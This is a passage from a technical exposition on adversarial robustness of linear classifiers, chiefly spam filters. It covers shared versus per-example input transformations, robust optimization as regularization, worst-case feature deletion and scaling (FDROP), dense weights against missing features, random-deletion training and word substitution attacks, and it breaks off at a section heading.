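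An affine map x → Ax + b has to preserve only the linear relations whose coefficients add up to zero, because appending a constant 1 to every example adds the condition c₁ + … + cₙ = 0 to each relation. The coefficients above, ⅔, ⅔ and −1, add up to ⅓, so an affine map doesn't have to preserve that relation. The map with A = [1 3; 0 −2] and b = (−6, 6) changes the first email to (0, 4) and leaves the other two unchanged, but it also gives an empty email a "free" count of −6. The changes to these three emails determine what happens to any fourth. For example, (5, 1) is the first email minus the second plus the third, so it has to become (0, 4) − (0, 2) + (2, 2) = (2, 4).

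With one matrix per class, only linear relations between examples of the same class limit the possible changes. The two spam emails, (3, 1) and (2, 2), are linearly independent, so the matrix [−0.5 1.5; 1.5 −0.5] can change the first to (0, 4) and keep the second, while the legitimate email gets the identity. An adversary needs to know the labels to use class-wise matrices. Someone who poisons labelled training data knows them, as in Sadasivan and colleagues' blur attack, which uses one filter per class. A spammer at test time also meets this requirement, because spammers edit only their own messages.

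When both versions of the data are available, an investigator can test for a shared matrix by regressing each new feature on all the old ones. A shared matrix A turns the data matrix X into XAᵀ, whose columns are weighted sums of the columns of X, so such a matrix exists if all the residuals are zero.

The condition restricts the adversary only when the originals are linearly dependent, which is certain once n exceeds d. Spambase has 4,601 emails and 57 features, so a shared matrix has 3,249 entries, while choosing a target for every email means choosing 262,257 numbers. But a greyscale picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features, so if 50,000 such pictures are linearly independent, one matrix can turn them into any 50,000 other pictures. To find that matrix, the adversary must already have the pictures.

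### What sharing costs the adversary

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* uses the usual definition of the adversarial error rate, which averages the losses after the adversary finds the worst perturbation for each example. With a shared matrix, the adversary instead picks the one matrix with the worst average loss. This loss cannot exceed the average of the separate worst-case losses. For a linear classifier and the sum of all margins, the gap has an exact formula.

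With per-example matrices and ‖A − I‖ ≤ ε, each example can move a distance of ε‖xᵢ‖ in the direction that hurts most. Its margin falls by ε‖w‖‖xᵢ‖, so the sum of margins falls by

ε‖w‖ · Σ‖xᵢ‖.

With a shared matrix, the sum of margins is Σ yᵢ w·(Axᵢ) = w·(As), where s = Σ yᵢxᵢ adds the spam vectors and subtracts the legitimate ones. The adversary is in effect attacking the single vector s. By the result about the ball, As can be any point within ε‖s‖ of s, so the sum of margins falls by at most

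ε‖w‖ · ‖Σ yᵢxᵢ‖.

For the three emails, s = (3, 1) − (0, 2) + (2, 2) = (5, 1), which has length 5.10. The lengths of the emails add up to 7.99, so sharing one matrix reduces the damage the adversary can do by 36 per cent. With the weights (0.5, −1) and ε = 0.1, per-example matrices lower the sum of margins by 0.89, and the best shared matrix lowers it by 0.57. The shared matrix is roughly [0.96 −0.01; 0.09 1.02]. It lowers the margins of the two spam emails by 0.35 and 0.26 but raises that of the legitimate email by 0.04.

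The length of s is also the largest total margin that any weight vector of length 1 can achieve on the data, so sharing one matrix protects a linear classifier least on data where linear classifiers work well. If the labels have nothing to do with the features, the terms of s mostly cancel. For 10,000 examples of length 1 with random labels, ‖s‖ is around 100, and a shared matrix does about 1 per cent of the damage of per-example matrices. If instead some w of length 1 gives an average margin of 0.5 on those examples, then ‖s‖ is at least 5,000, and a shared matrix does at least half the damage of per-example matrices.

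A shared added vector is much weaker than a shared matrix. Adding δ to every example changes the sum of margins by (w·δ)Σyᵢ, which is zero when the two classes are equally large, because any decrease in one class's margins is matched by an increase in the other's. A shared matrix can still lower the sum in that case, since it can move different examples in different directions.

#### Scaling features

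Now let the adversary only scale features, by factors between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With sⱼ for entry j of s and xᵢⱼ for feature j of example i, the worst fall in the sum of margins is

ε Σⱼ |wⱼ||sⱼ| for a shared diagonal matrix and ε Σⱼ |wⱼ| Σᵢ|xᵢⱼ| for per-example ones.

The word "free" occurs only in spam, so |sⱼ| and Σᵢ|xᵢⱼ| are both 5, and sharing a matrix does not reduce the damage on that feature. The word "meeting" occurs in both classes, and its signed total is 1 while its plain total is 5. The total damage is 0.5·5 + 1·1 = 3.5 with a shared matrix and 0.5·5 + 1·5 = 7.5 without one, so sharing reduces the damage by more than half.

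When features are never negative, class-wise scaling does exactly as much damage here as per-example scaling. The best attack on any spam email is to shrink every feature with a positive weight and enlarge every feature with a negative weight, so the same diagonal matrix is the worst one for all spam emails, and the opposite choice is the worst one for all legitimate emails. This holds for any loss that falls as the margin rises, and for pixel values as well as word counts.

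The table gives the largest fall in the sum of margins for the three emails. The length limit in the last row makes its per-example damage equal to that in the first row.

| Permitted change | Per example | Per class | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any matrix with ‖A − I‖ ≤ 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Scaling by factors from 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Adding a vector of length up to 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.30 |

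#### From margins to the hinge loss

The sum of margins treats all examples alike, whereas the hinge loss ignores examples with a margin above 1. An adversary who wants to raise the total hinge loss can therefore ignore them too. If mᵢ is the original margin of example i, the worst total hinge loss under a shared matrix is the largest value of

Σ (1 − mᵢ) + ε‖w‖ · ‖Σ yᵢxᵢ‖,

where both sums run over the same subset of examples and the adversary picks the subset. For the three emails, the best subset is the two spam emails. Their vectors point in similar directions, so little cancels, and the loss rises from 2.5 to 3.15, against 3.17 with per-example matrices. Sharing costs the adversary almost nothing in this case, because the legitimate email has a margin of 2 and never enters the sum.

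The formula is exact, but n examples have 2ⁿ subsets, so checking them all is infeasible for a large dataset. Globerson and co-authors face a similar problem in their chapter on feature deletion in the book edited by Quiñonero Candela and colleagues. Forcing the adversary to delete the same features from every example makes the worst case less pessimistic, but they know of no efficient way to compute it. Per-example matrices are easier because the maximum can be computed separately for each example.

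### Robustness as a penalty on the weights

In the formulas for the sum of margins, the damage is a constant times ‖w‖. A learner who expects such an adversary should therefore penalise large weights, as ridge regression does. Adding such a penalty is called regularization. Research on robust optimization, which looks for the decision with the best worst case, has shown that several kinds of permitted change to the data correspond exactly to penalties. In these results the adversary acts after the learner has fixed w, as in evasion.

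El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, minimise the worst-case error of a regression when the data matrix X and the labels y may both be wrong. Let Δ be a table of changes to X, and let the Frobenius norm of Δ and the label changes together be at most ρ. As the survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) states the result, the worst-case length of the residual is

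‖Xw − y‖ + ρ√(‖w‖² + 1).

The 1 under the root is there because the labels can change too. If only X can change, the penalty is ρ‖w‖. Changing X by Δ adds Δw to the original residual r = Xw − y. This added vector has length at most ρ‖w‖ and does the most harm when it has that length and points along r. The choice Δ = ρrwᵀ/(‖r‖‖w‖) meets both conditions by moving every example along w in proportion to its error.

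Ridge regression squares both terms, but this only changes the scale of λ. The ridge weights for the three emails with λ = 2, (0.41, −0.17), also minimise ‖Xw − y‖ + ρ‖w‖ for ρ = 1.07. They are therefore the best protection against any change to the table of word counts with a Frobenius norm of up to 1.07, compared with 4.69 for the table.

#### Limits per feature

The penalty depends on the shape of the set of permitted changes. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, give each feature its own limit, so that column j of X may change by a vector of length up to cⱼ. The worst-case residual length is ‖Xw − y‖ + Σ cⱼ|wⱼ|. The adversary reaches it by moving each column parallel to the residual, in a direction that depends on the sign of that column's weight. When all the cⱼ are equal, minimizing this quantity gives the Lasso, a regression method that often sets many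 weights to exactly zero.

If the adversary can remove the whole correlation between feature j and the remaining error with a change of length cⱼ, using that feature does not reduce the worst-case error. The Lasso therefore sets its coefficient to zero. The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) accordingly describes the Lasso as relying only on the most stable features.

Scaling features by a shared diagonal matrix fits inside this set. A factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε changes column j by at most ε times its length. For the emails, the columns are (3, 0, 2) and (1, 2, 2), with lengths 3.61 and 3, so the matching penalty is ε(3.61|w₁| + 3|w₂|), where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of "free" and "meeting". This penalty overstates the threat, because scaling can only lengthen or shorten a column, while the adversary in the Lasso result can push it in any direction.

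#### Limits per example

*Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization in linear and matrix regression* (Bertsimas and Copenhaver, 2014) covers the case in which each example may move by up to λ. If the loss is the sum of absolute errors, the penalty is nλ‖w‖, which grows with the number of examples n. With per-example matrices, example i may move by up to ε‖xᵢ‖, and the penalty becomes ε‖w‖Σ‖xᵢ‖, the same expression as for the sum of margins.

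Such a penalty can be far too cautious because it assumes that every example suffers its worst change at once. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) instead limits the sum of the distances that the adversary moves the examples to at most c. It shows that the worst total hinge loss then equals the original loss plus c‖w‖, whatever the number of examples. This is essentially the objective of a support vector machine, a classifier trained on the hinge loss with a penalty on the weights.

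The proof works because the adversary can use the whole budget on a single misclassified example, where every bit of movement raises the loss. It assumes that no linear classifier gets all the examples right, so there is always a misclassified example. If all margins are well above 1, an adversary with a small budget cannot raise the loss, and the penalty overestimates the damage.

If each example had its own limit of c, the total movement could reach nc and the penalty could be up to n times as large. Xu and colleagues use this difference to explain why ordinary regularized classifiers often outperform classifiers built for separate worst cases when the disturbance is more like noise than an attack.

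| Permitted change to the data | Loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm of all changes to X at most ρ | ‖Xw − y‖ | ρ‖w‖ |
| Same limit, with label changes included | ‖Xw − y‖ | ρ√(‖w‖² + 1) |
| Feature column j changes by at most cⱼ | ‖Xw − y‖ | Σ cⱼ\|wⱼ\| |
| Each example moves by at most λ | Sum of absolute errors | nλ‖w‖ |
| Each example moves by at most λ | Largest absolute error | λ‖w‖ |
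| All movements add up to at most c | Total hinge loss, classes not separable | c‖w‖ |

#### A shared matrix does not fit the pattern

Under a shared matrix, the change to the data matrix is Δ = X(A − I)ᵀ, so every changed column is still a weighted sum of the original columns. In least-squares regression, the residual is perpendicular to every column of X, and a shared matrix can only add weighted sums of those columns to it. The adversary can therefore lengthen the residual only by adding a vector perpendicular to it.

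For the three emails, the least-squares weights (0.56, −0.32) leave a residual of length 0.73. With ε = 0.1, per-example matrices can raise it to 1.02, but a shared matrix can raise it only to 0.78. Bertsimas and Copenhaver prove that a penalty gives an upper limit on the worst case for any bounded and closed set of changes. For the shared matrix here, that limit is 1.00, an increase of 0.27, which is about five times the 0.05 increase the matrix can cause.

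They also show that the mismatch can be large in other settings. If every entry of X may change by up to λ and the loss is ‖Xw − y‖, the worst-case loss lies between the original loss plus a penalty of λΣ|wⱼ| and the original loss plus √n times that penalty. For the 4,601 emails in Spambase, √n is about 68. When the robust and regularized problems are not equivalent, they may have no solution in common at any penalty strength.

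A learner can still prepare for a shared matrix. El Ghaoui and Lebret compute the robust weights in polynomial time when the changes to the data have a known structure, such as equal entries along each diagonal. A shared matrix also imposes a structure, because all n·d changes to X are linear functions of the d² entries of A − I.

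## Worst-case deletion and scaling of features at test time

A spammer can drop a word from a message no matter how often it occurs. For this kind of tampering, a limit on the number of deleted features is more natural than a limit on ‖A − I‖, which is exactly 1 whether the adversary deletes one feature or all of them. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) let the adversary set K features of each test example to zero and look for the linear classifier that does best against the worst choice. Each example thus gets its own diagonal matrix, with K zeros and d − K ones on the diagonal. Their training method, FDROP, prepares for the worst case because nobody knows in advance which features will disappear.

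### The worst deletions for one email

The margin of an example is a sum of contributions, y·wⱼxⱼ for each feature j, and deleting a feature removes its contribution. The adversary therefore does most harm by deleting the K features with the largest contributions. Take a spam email (y = +1) with five features, and let K = 2:

| Feature | Count | Weight | Contribution | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
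| "free" | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| "complimentary" | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "winner" | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| "click" | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "meeting" | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Margin | | | 2.0 | −0.3 |

The hinge loss rises from 0 to 1.3, and the spam passes the filter. The adversary can find this attack just by sorting, even though the number of possible deletions grows very fast with d and K. The formula requires exactly K deletions, but most words in the vocabulary are absent from any one email, so the adversary can use spare deletions on words with a count of zero.

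A learner who expects this attack can spread the weight more evenly. The weights (0.25, 0.75, 0.375, 0.75, −1) also give the email a margin of 2.0, but now each of the four spam words contributes 0.75. Deleting any two of them leaves a margin of 0.5, and the classifier is still right. The new weights have a larger squared length, 2.33 instead of 1.66. FDROP has to balance the two, since it minimizes

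½‖w‖² + C · (sum of the worst-case hinge losses),

where the constant C sets how much errors count relative to the penalty on large weights.

### From a game to a quadratic program

This problem nests the adversary's maximization inside the learner's minimization, a form that standard solvers do not accept. Globerson and Roweis remove the inner maximization in two steps.

Let cⱼ be the contribution of feature j, and let αⱼ be 1 if the adversary deletes feature j and 0 if not. The adversary maximizes Σ αⱼcⱼ subject to Σ αⱼ = K. Allowing αⱼ to be a fraction between 0 and 1 does not change the maximum. Shifting part of a deletion from a smaller contribution to a larger one never reduces the damage, so deleting whole features is always among the best choices. For example, deleting half of each of the four spam words also uses two deletions, but under the original weights it removes only 1.5 from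 the margin, against 2.3 for deleting "free" and "winner".

With fractions allowed, the adversary's problem is a linear program, and it has a companion minimization, its dual, with the same optimal value. The dual is to minimize

Kz + Σ vⱼ, subject to vⱼ ≥ 0 and z + vⱼ ≥ cⱼ for every j.

Here z is a threshold, and vⱼ is the amount by which feature j's contribution exceeds it, or zero if it doesn't. Any K features together contribute at most Kz + Σ vⱼ, so the dual never falls below the true damage. With z = 0.5, the excess is 1 for "free" and 0.3 for "winner", and the bound is 2 · 0.5 + 1.3 = 2.3, exactly the damage in the table. A poorly chosen z gives a looser bound, such as 2.5 for z = 1.

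Both players' problems are now minimizations, so a solver can choose w, z and v together. The penalty is quadratic and the constraints are linear, so this is a quadratic program, and solvers can find its global minimum in polynomial time. But the program is large. Every example needs its own z and its own v, which has one entry per feature, so there are on the order of n·d variables, while an ordinary support vector machine (SVM) needs n + d. Globerson and Roweis put the practical limit at around a thousand examples and a thousand features.

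The later chapter by Globerson and co-authors, in the book edited by Quiñonero Candela and colleagues, avoids this limit. For the current weights, the method finds the K features in each training example whose deletion most increases the loss, then computes the slope of the total loss with those features removed. Because the loss is convex, the slope gives a linear lower bound on it. The method then chooses new weights that minimize the penalty plus the highest of all the bounds found so far, and repeats. It needed at most a few hundred rounds, and the computation per round grows only in proportion to n·d.

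FDROP does not extend easily to non-linear classifiers. SVMs usually become non-linear through kernels, functions that replace the dot products between examples. The weights FDROP finds are weighted sums of partly deleted examples, so dot products between the original examples are not enough.

### Deleting the same features from every example

A dead pixel or a broken sensor removes the same feature from every example. Globerson and Roweis describe a uniform variant of their game for this case, in which the adversary applies one diagonal matrix to all examples. This adversary is weaker than one that can choose a different matrix for each example, but the worst case is harder to compute.

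For a single example, the hinge loss never falls when the margin shrinks, so the adversary only has to minimize the margin, and each feature can be judged separately. This no longer works for a sum of hinge losses. Deleting a feature can lower one margin and raise another, and a drop in a margin costs nothing while the margin stays above 1. Let the weights of "free", "winner" and "meeting" be (1, 1, −1), and take a spam email (2, 2, 1) and a legitimate email (0, 0, 1):

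| Deleted from both emails | Margin of spam | Margin of legitimate email | Total hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| "free" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "winner" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "meeting" | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| "free" and "meeting" | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| "free" and "winner" | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Deleting either "free" or "winner" alone does no harm, but deleting both is the worst attack with K = 2. With separate deletions for each email, the total loss would be 3.

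In general, the total loss is a convex function of the α shared by all examples. Its maximum still lies at a choice of whole features, but maximizing a convex function is not a convex problem, and a search can get stuck at a choice that no small change improves. The worst-case loss is still convex in w, but it is difficult to compute for even one w. The problem would be easy if the adversary only wanted to lower the sum of margins. Deleting feature j lowers that sum by wⱼsⱼ, where s is the signed sum of the examples, so the adversary could delete the K features with the largest wⱼsⱼ.

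One can always try every set of K features, but Globerson and Roweis found that K often had to be around 10. Spambase has 57 features, which gives about 43 billion sets of 10.

*Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting* (2025) uses a greedy search instead. The search starts with all features available, measures the loss over the whole dataset for each possible deletion, and keeps the deletion that raises the loss most. It repeats this until it reaches the permitted number of missing features or the loss stops rising. Deleting ten of 57 features takes at most 525 loss evaluations. The search is fast enough to use in practice but is not guaranteed to find the worst case. On the two emails above, it would delete "meeting" first and end with a loss of 1, while the worst case is 2.

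### Where FDROP helped and where it stopped helping

Globerson and Roweis compared FDROP with a linear SVM, mostly on small training sets, where a classifier is most likely to rely too heavily on a few features. They began with artificial data with 20 features. The first feature had a true weight of 5 and the others had −2. In the test data, they deleted the first feature with varying probability. The SVM's error rate rose with that probability, while FDROP's, with K = 1, stayed roughly constant. All the error rates were between 20 and 30 per cent. During training, FDROP's simulated adversary had deleted the first feature from every positive example that had it.

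The next test used MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Globerson and Roweis chose twelve pairs of digits that are hard for an SVM to tell apart, such as 4 and 9, and trained on 50 images of each digit. They then deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels from the test images. Error rates ranged from roughly 10 to 40 per cent, and FDROP's rose more slowly than the SVM's as more pixels were deleted. Pictures of the simulated attacks show that by deleting 50 pixels, the adversary could make a five look much like a three, or an eight much like a five.

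However, the pixels deleted from the test images were random, so this experiment did not measure performance against the worst-case deletions FDROP trains for. The random deletion also explains why the best K was smaller than the number of missing pixels. For the digits 4 and 7 with 50 pixels missing, K = 25 worked best, because 25 well-chosen deletions do as much harm as a larger number of random ones.

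On Spambase, with only 50 training emails, FDROP beat the SVM even when no words were missing. Globerson and Roweis suggest that the SVM overfitted or that the kind of spam had changed within the data. They also tested both methods on 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox, using 185 word features, and FDROP did better for up to 20 deletions. Beyond that, too little of each message was left for either method to use, and both approached an error rate of about 40 per cent, the same as calling every email legitimate.

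The later chapter tested FDROP on a larger spam problem with 206,908 word features. The training set was 4,000 emails from one inbox, and the test set was 7,500 emails from three others. With K = 14, FDROP reached 86.63 per cent accuracy, compared with 77.20 per cent for the SVM. Nobody had deleted any words, so the gain came from handling ordinary differences between inboxes. The result supports using FDROP to avoid relying on a few words, but it is little evidence of how well FDROP resists deliberate attacks.

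FDROP can also do worse than an ordinary SVM. If no features disappear, or the training set is large enough, preparing for deletions only makes the classifier too conservative. Globerson and co-authors therefore choose K using separate validation data and allow K = 0, which turns FDROP back into an SVM. This safeguard requires validation data that resemble the test data. In the digit experiments, the validation images had the same number of missing pixels as the test images, but a real defender may not know that number.

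### Scaling between a minimum and a maximum factor

Spammers also repeat words that make a message look legitimate, and deletion cannot represent this repetition. *Convex Learning with Invariances* (Teo, Globerson and colleagues, 2007) lets the adversary multiply up to K features of each example by factors between l and u, where l ≤ 1 ≤ u. Deletion is the special case l = 0 and u = 1.

The adversary again shrinks features that raise the margin and enlarges those that lower it. Multiplying a feature with a positive cⱼ by l lowers the margin by cⱼ(1 − l), and multiplying one with a negative cⱼ by u lowers it by |cⱼ|(u − 1). The adversary then changes the K features with the largest falls. For the five-word email with its original weights, l = 0.5 and u = 1.5, the falls are

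- "free": 0.75
- "complimentary": 0.15
- "winner": 0.4
- "click": 0.2
- "meeting": 0.5

With K = 2, the adversary halves the count of "free" and multiplies the count of "meeting" by 1.5, which lowers the margin from 2.0 to 0.75. With u = 8, increasing the count of "meeting" alone lowers the margin by 7.

The algorithm sorts the contributions once and works inward from both ends of the list. At each step, it compares the fall from enlarging the most negative remaining contribution with the fall from shrinking the most positive one, and makes the more harmful change. After K steps, it has found the worst case. Sorting takes most of the time, so the running time grows as d log d.

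Teo and colleagues tested this on the same spam data as the later chapter, but preprocessed it differently. Accuracy was 74.75 per cent with an ordinary hinge loss, 81.73 per cent with FDROP and 83.71 per cent with scaling. The best settings on separate tuning data were K = 10, l = 0.5 and u = 8, so training allowed for much larger increases than decreases. As in the chapter's test, nobody had tampered with the test emails.

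Teo and colleagues mention spammers who insert common words. Scaling cannot do this, so it still leaves out an important part of the threat. The model also permits fractional counts, such as one and a half occurrences of "meeting", which no real email has.

Their training method works for any set of manipulations whose worst member can be found efficiently. In another experiment, they gave the adversary a list of 20 small shifts, rotations, stretches and shears to apply to handwritten digits. Each can be written as a fixed matrix, so the adversary tries all 20 on each image. With 10 to 50 training images per digit, the method clearly outperformed an SVM trained without these changes.

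### Missing and corrupted features, and why dense weights help

Some features matter more than others or are harder to remove. Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, give each feature j a value vⱼ and let the adversary delete any set of features whose values total at most N. If every value is 1, N is again a limit on the number of deletions.

Dekel and Shamir's classifier must reach a margin that depends on the total value of the features the adversary leaves intact. If the features are worth 40 in total and the adversary can delete up to N = 20, the classifier needs a margin of γ after the largest permitted deletion and 2γ when nothing is missing. Writing this out directly requires a separate constraint for every permitted deletion, and the number of constraints can grow exponentially with the number of features. Dekel and Shamir use duality,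 much as FDROP does, to reduce the problem to a linear program with on the order of n·d variables. The linear program is exact when every feature's value is 0 or 1 and N is a whole number. Otherwise, it is a conservative approximation.

The method requires every weight to lie between −C and C instead of penalizing ‖w‖². A squared penalty still lets the learner put most of the weight on the best feature, and an SVM will rely almost completely on a feature that always equals the label. A limit on the largest weight makes the learner use other features as well, and using more of them adds no penalty. The resulting weights are dense, meaning that many are non-zero. If m features contribute equally to a margin, deleting K of them removes a fraction K/m of it. Deleting two features removes half the margin if there are four, but only a twentieth if there are forty.

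The Lasso, which sets many weights to zero, is the best protection against an adversary who can move each feature column only a limited distance. The damage from that adversary depends on the sum of the absolute weights, however they are distributed. But an adversary who deletes features does more damage when the weight is concentrated on a few of them, so a classifier that is robust to one of these adversaries can be fragile against the other.

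Dekel and Shamir illustrate the difference with 1,000 artificial examples that have 20 ordinary features and two exact copies of the label. They flipped a fifth of the labels at random, so the ordinary features could not predict them perfectly. Their classifier and an SVM both made no errors when one copy was deleted. When both copies were deleted, the SVM's error rate was 47.7 per cent, close to guessing, and theirs was 22 per cent, slightly above the best possible rate of 20 per cent. They helped their method by assigning each copy a value of 10 and every other feature a value of 1.

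Instead of deleting features, the adversary may replace them with random noise. Dekel and Shamir assume that all features lie between −1 and 1 and that the noise averages zero. Some of the noise's effects then cancel. If 100 features are corrupted with independent noise, a margin of about 25C from the remaining features keeps the chance that the noise flips the answer below 5 per cent. An adversary who also chose the 100 values could reduce the margin by up to 100C. With many redundant features, random corruption is not much worse than deletion.

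In *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009) tested these classifiers against a simulated adversary that deletes the features with the largest contributions relative to their values. Their methods did about as well as FDROP on Spambase and a breast cancer dataset, and better on two sets of handwritten digits, where neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. Their methods and FDROP both beat an ordinary SVM in all the deletion tests.

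The digit results depend on the value assigned to each pixel, which determines how hard it is to delete. The most informative pixels were the hardest to delete. When every pixel had the same value, even a few deletions ruined all the classifiers, including the robust ones. Dense weights help only if the information is spread over more features than the adversary can remove.

An adversary who can set a feature to any value can defeat every linear classifier that uses it, since one sufficiently extreme value decides the score. *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features* (Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues, 2019) defends against this by training separate classifiers on different groups of features and taking a majority vote. For example, if 900 features are divided into nine groups of 100, four corrupted features can affect at most four votes, which leaves a majority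 of five. With 25 classifiers trained to recognize italic characters in the Arial font, the error rate was about 6 per cent without an attack and at most 10 per cent on the test data with any five features corrupted. Using smaller groups allows the vote to tolerate more corrupted features, but gives each classifier less information.

### Random deletion as the average case

Sensors usually fail without anyone choosing which ones. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues, 2014) therefore minimizes the average loss under random deletion instead of the worst-case loss. Each feature is deleted with probability q, independently of the others, and the surviving features are divided by 1 − q so that each corrupted example equals the original on average. This corruption multiplies each example by a random diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are either 0 or 1/(1 −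 q).

Random deletion does much less harm than worst-case deletion. In the five-word email with its original weights, only one of the ten pairs of deletions makes the classifier misclassify it. The margin averages 1.2 after two random deletions and falls to −0.3 after the worst two.

Training does not require generating any corrupted copies. For the squared error, the average over all possible deletions is

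(w·x − y)² + q/(1 − q) · Σ wⱼ²xⱼ².

The second term, the variance of the score, works like a ridge penalty that is heavier for features with larger values. It also favours spreading the weight across features. With q = 0.4, it equals 2.76 for the email's original weights and 2.17 for the more even ones, although both give the intact email the same score.

In an MNIST test with half of the pixels deleted at random, training for random deletion cut the error rate by 40 per cent with the squared loss and by 60 per cent with the logistic loss, a smooth relative of the hinge loss. The logistic version beat FDROP at every level of deletion. *Dropout Training for Support Vector Machines* (2014) reports a similar result for the hinge loss, which consistently beat FDROP and an ordinary SVM when more than 10 per cent of the features were missing. The advantage therefore does not come from the choice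 of loss alone.

van der Maaten and colleagues conclude that it is better to prepare for the average case. Their evidence supports this for features that disappear at random. It does not cover an adversary who picks the most damaging features, since neither study's MNIST test included one.

Random deletion can still give guarantees against an adversary when the classifier also uses it at test time. *AdaptDel* (2025) does this with randomized smoothing, in which the final answer depends on how a classifier labels many randomly shortened copies of the input. If one label wins by a wide enough margin, a small enough change to the input cannot change the answer. *AdaptDel* lets the deletion rate depend on the input's length, and an earlier guarantee for a constant rate is a special case. Unlike FDROP, smoothing does not need a linear classifier, but it has to run the classifier many times for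 each input.

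## Substituting one feature for another

A spammer who deletes the word "free" removes part of the offer, but one who replaces it with "complimentary" keeps the offer and still removes a word the filter relies on. A limit on the number of deletions makes sense partly because a message that loses too many words stops being useful to its sender. A similar limit on substitutions is harder to justify, since a message can keep its meaning after most of its words have changed.

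### What evasion costs the attacker

Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, start from the message x that a spammer would send if there were no filter. They treat every spam message in the training data as the ideal message of a separate adversary, who solves

minimise c(x', x) over all x' that the classifier labels −1,

where c is the cost of departing from the ideal. Two budgets limit the search. The adversary can try only a fixed number of messages on the filter, because each trial means sending real emails, and won't accept a cost above a second limit. If the search finds nothing affordable, the adversary sends the ideal message unchanged.

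An earlier paper, *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), measures cost by the weighted distance Σ aᵢ|x'ᵢ − xᵢ|, where aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. It proves that hiding a linear filter's weights gives limited protection. If features record only whether a word is present and every change costs 1, an attacker who can only query the filter can find an evasion that costs at most twice the minimum, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features.

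Under this cost, replacing "free" with "complimentary" costs 2, one for the word removed and one for the word added, so an attacker with a budget of 5 can make two replacements. Li and Vorobeychik instead give each feature a class of acceptable substitutes, which can include synonyms, such as "money" and "cash", or misspellings. Swaps within a class, which they call feature cross-substitution, cost nothing, but removing a word without replacing it still has a cost.

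### Why dropping features can help the attacker

Designers of text classifiers often keep only the most informative words as features, to save computation and avoid overfitting. Suppose a spam filter keeps "free" and drops "complimentary". Replacing "free" with "complimentary" then changes the filter's input in the same way as deleting "free". The fewer words the filter keeps, the more likely a substitute is to fall outside its vocabulary.

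Li and Vorobeychik tested this on three datasets. They ranked features by how much their frequency differed between the two classes and kept the top n. They then trained a naive Bayes classifier, which weighs each word separately, as well as a linear SVM, a non-linear SVM and a neural network.

| Dataset | Training and test examples | Balance | Features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 3,172 and 2,000 | Half spam | 5 to 1,000 |
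| Ling-spam emails | 1,158 and 289 | Five legitimate emails per spam | 5 to 500 |
| Internet advertisements | 476 and 119 | Four advertisements per other item | 5 to 200 |

A simulated attacker then altered the malicious test examples. Li and Vorobeychik report that the best number of features tended to be larger under attack, and that evasion could account for most of the test error. In the Enron tests, they treated words up to two letters apart as interchangeable. In their later paper, *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (2018), they also tried distances of three and four letters, and the larger groups of interchangeable words raised the error further.

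The evidence for the shift towards more features is weaker than the evidence for the damage. In the NeurIPS conference's published reviews of the 2014 paper, one reviewer saw no shift in most of the charts. Li and Vorobeychik replied that many of the curves are nearly flat, and that they had marked the smallest number of features that reached the minimum error. They added that they did not claim the effect was universal.

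### When a linear classifier is immune

A linear classifier is immune to a manipulation A if no input's score changes, so that w·(Ax) = w·x for every x. Because w·(Ax) = (Aᵀw)·x, this is true exactly when

Aᵀw = w.

If the two weight vectors differed in entry j, they would give different scores to an input containing only feature j. To be immune to a set of matrices, the classifier must satisfy the condition for each one.

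Let A replace a fraction p of feature j with feature k. Column j of A has 1 − p in row j and p in row k, so entry j of Aᵀw is (1 − p)wⱼ + pwₖ. For any p above zero, this equals wⱼ only if wⱼ = wₖ. A linear classifier is therefore immune to all substitutions within a class exactly when every feature in the class has the same weight. The fraction doesn't matter, so an adversary who picks a different matrix for each email has no advantage over one who must use the same matrix for all.

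With the earlier weights (0.5, 0.1, −1), replacing "free" with "complimentary" lowered the score of the email (3, 0, 1) from 0.5 to −0.7. If "complimentary" also has weight 0.5, both versions score 0.5, and the filter catches both. If both words instead get the average weight, 0.3, the substitution still doesn't change the score, but both versions score −0.1 and the filter lets them through.

A spammer wants only to lower the score, so replacing feature j with feature k is useless whenever wₖ ≥ wⱼ. If the spammer can also replace k with j, the two weights must be equal to make both substitutions useless.

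Equal weights can reduce accuracy when interchangeable words occur in different kinds of email. Suppose hotels write "complimentary" in their booking confirmations, and each of 100 emails contains exactly one of the three words:

| Word in the email | Spam | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| "free" | 40 | 0 |
| "complimentary" | 10 | 30 |
| "meeting" | 0 | 20 |

An unrestricted linear classifier can treat only "free" as spam and get 90 emails right. An immune classifier must give "free" and "complimentary" the same score. It does best by calling both spam, which gets 70 right and blocks 30 hotel confirmations.

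If all 40 spammers who wrote "free" switch to "complimentary", the unrestricted classifier misses every spam message and its accuracy falls to 50 per cent, while the immune classifier stays at 70 per cent. No classifier that uses only these counts could do better against that attack, because 50 spam messages and 30 legitimate ones would have identical counts. The immune classifier is the more accurate of the two here once more than 20 of the 40 spammers switch.

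### Two defences

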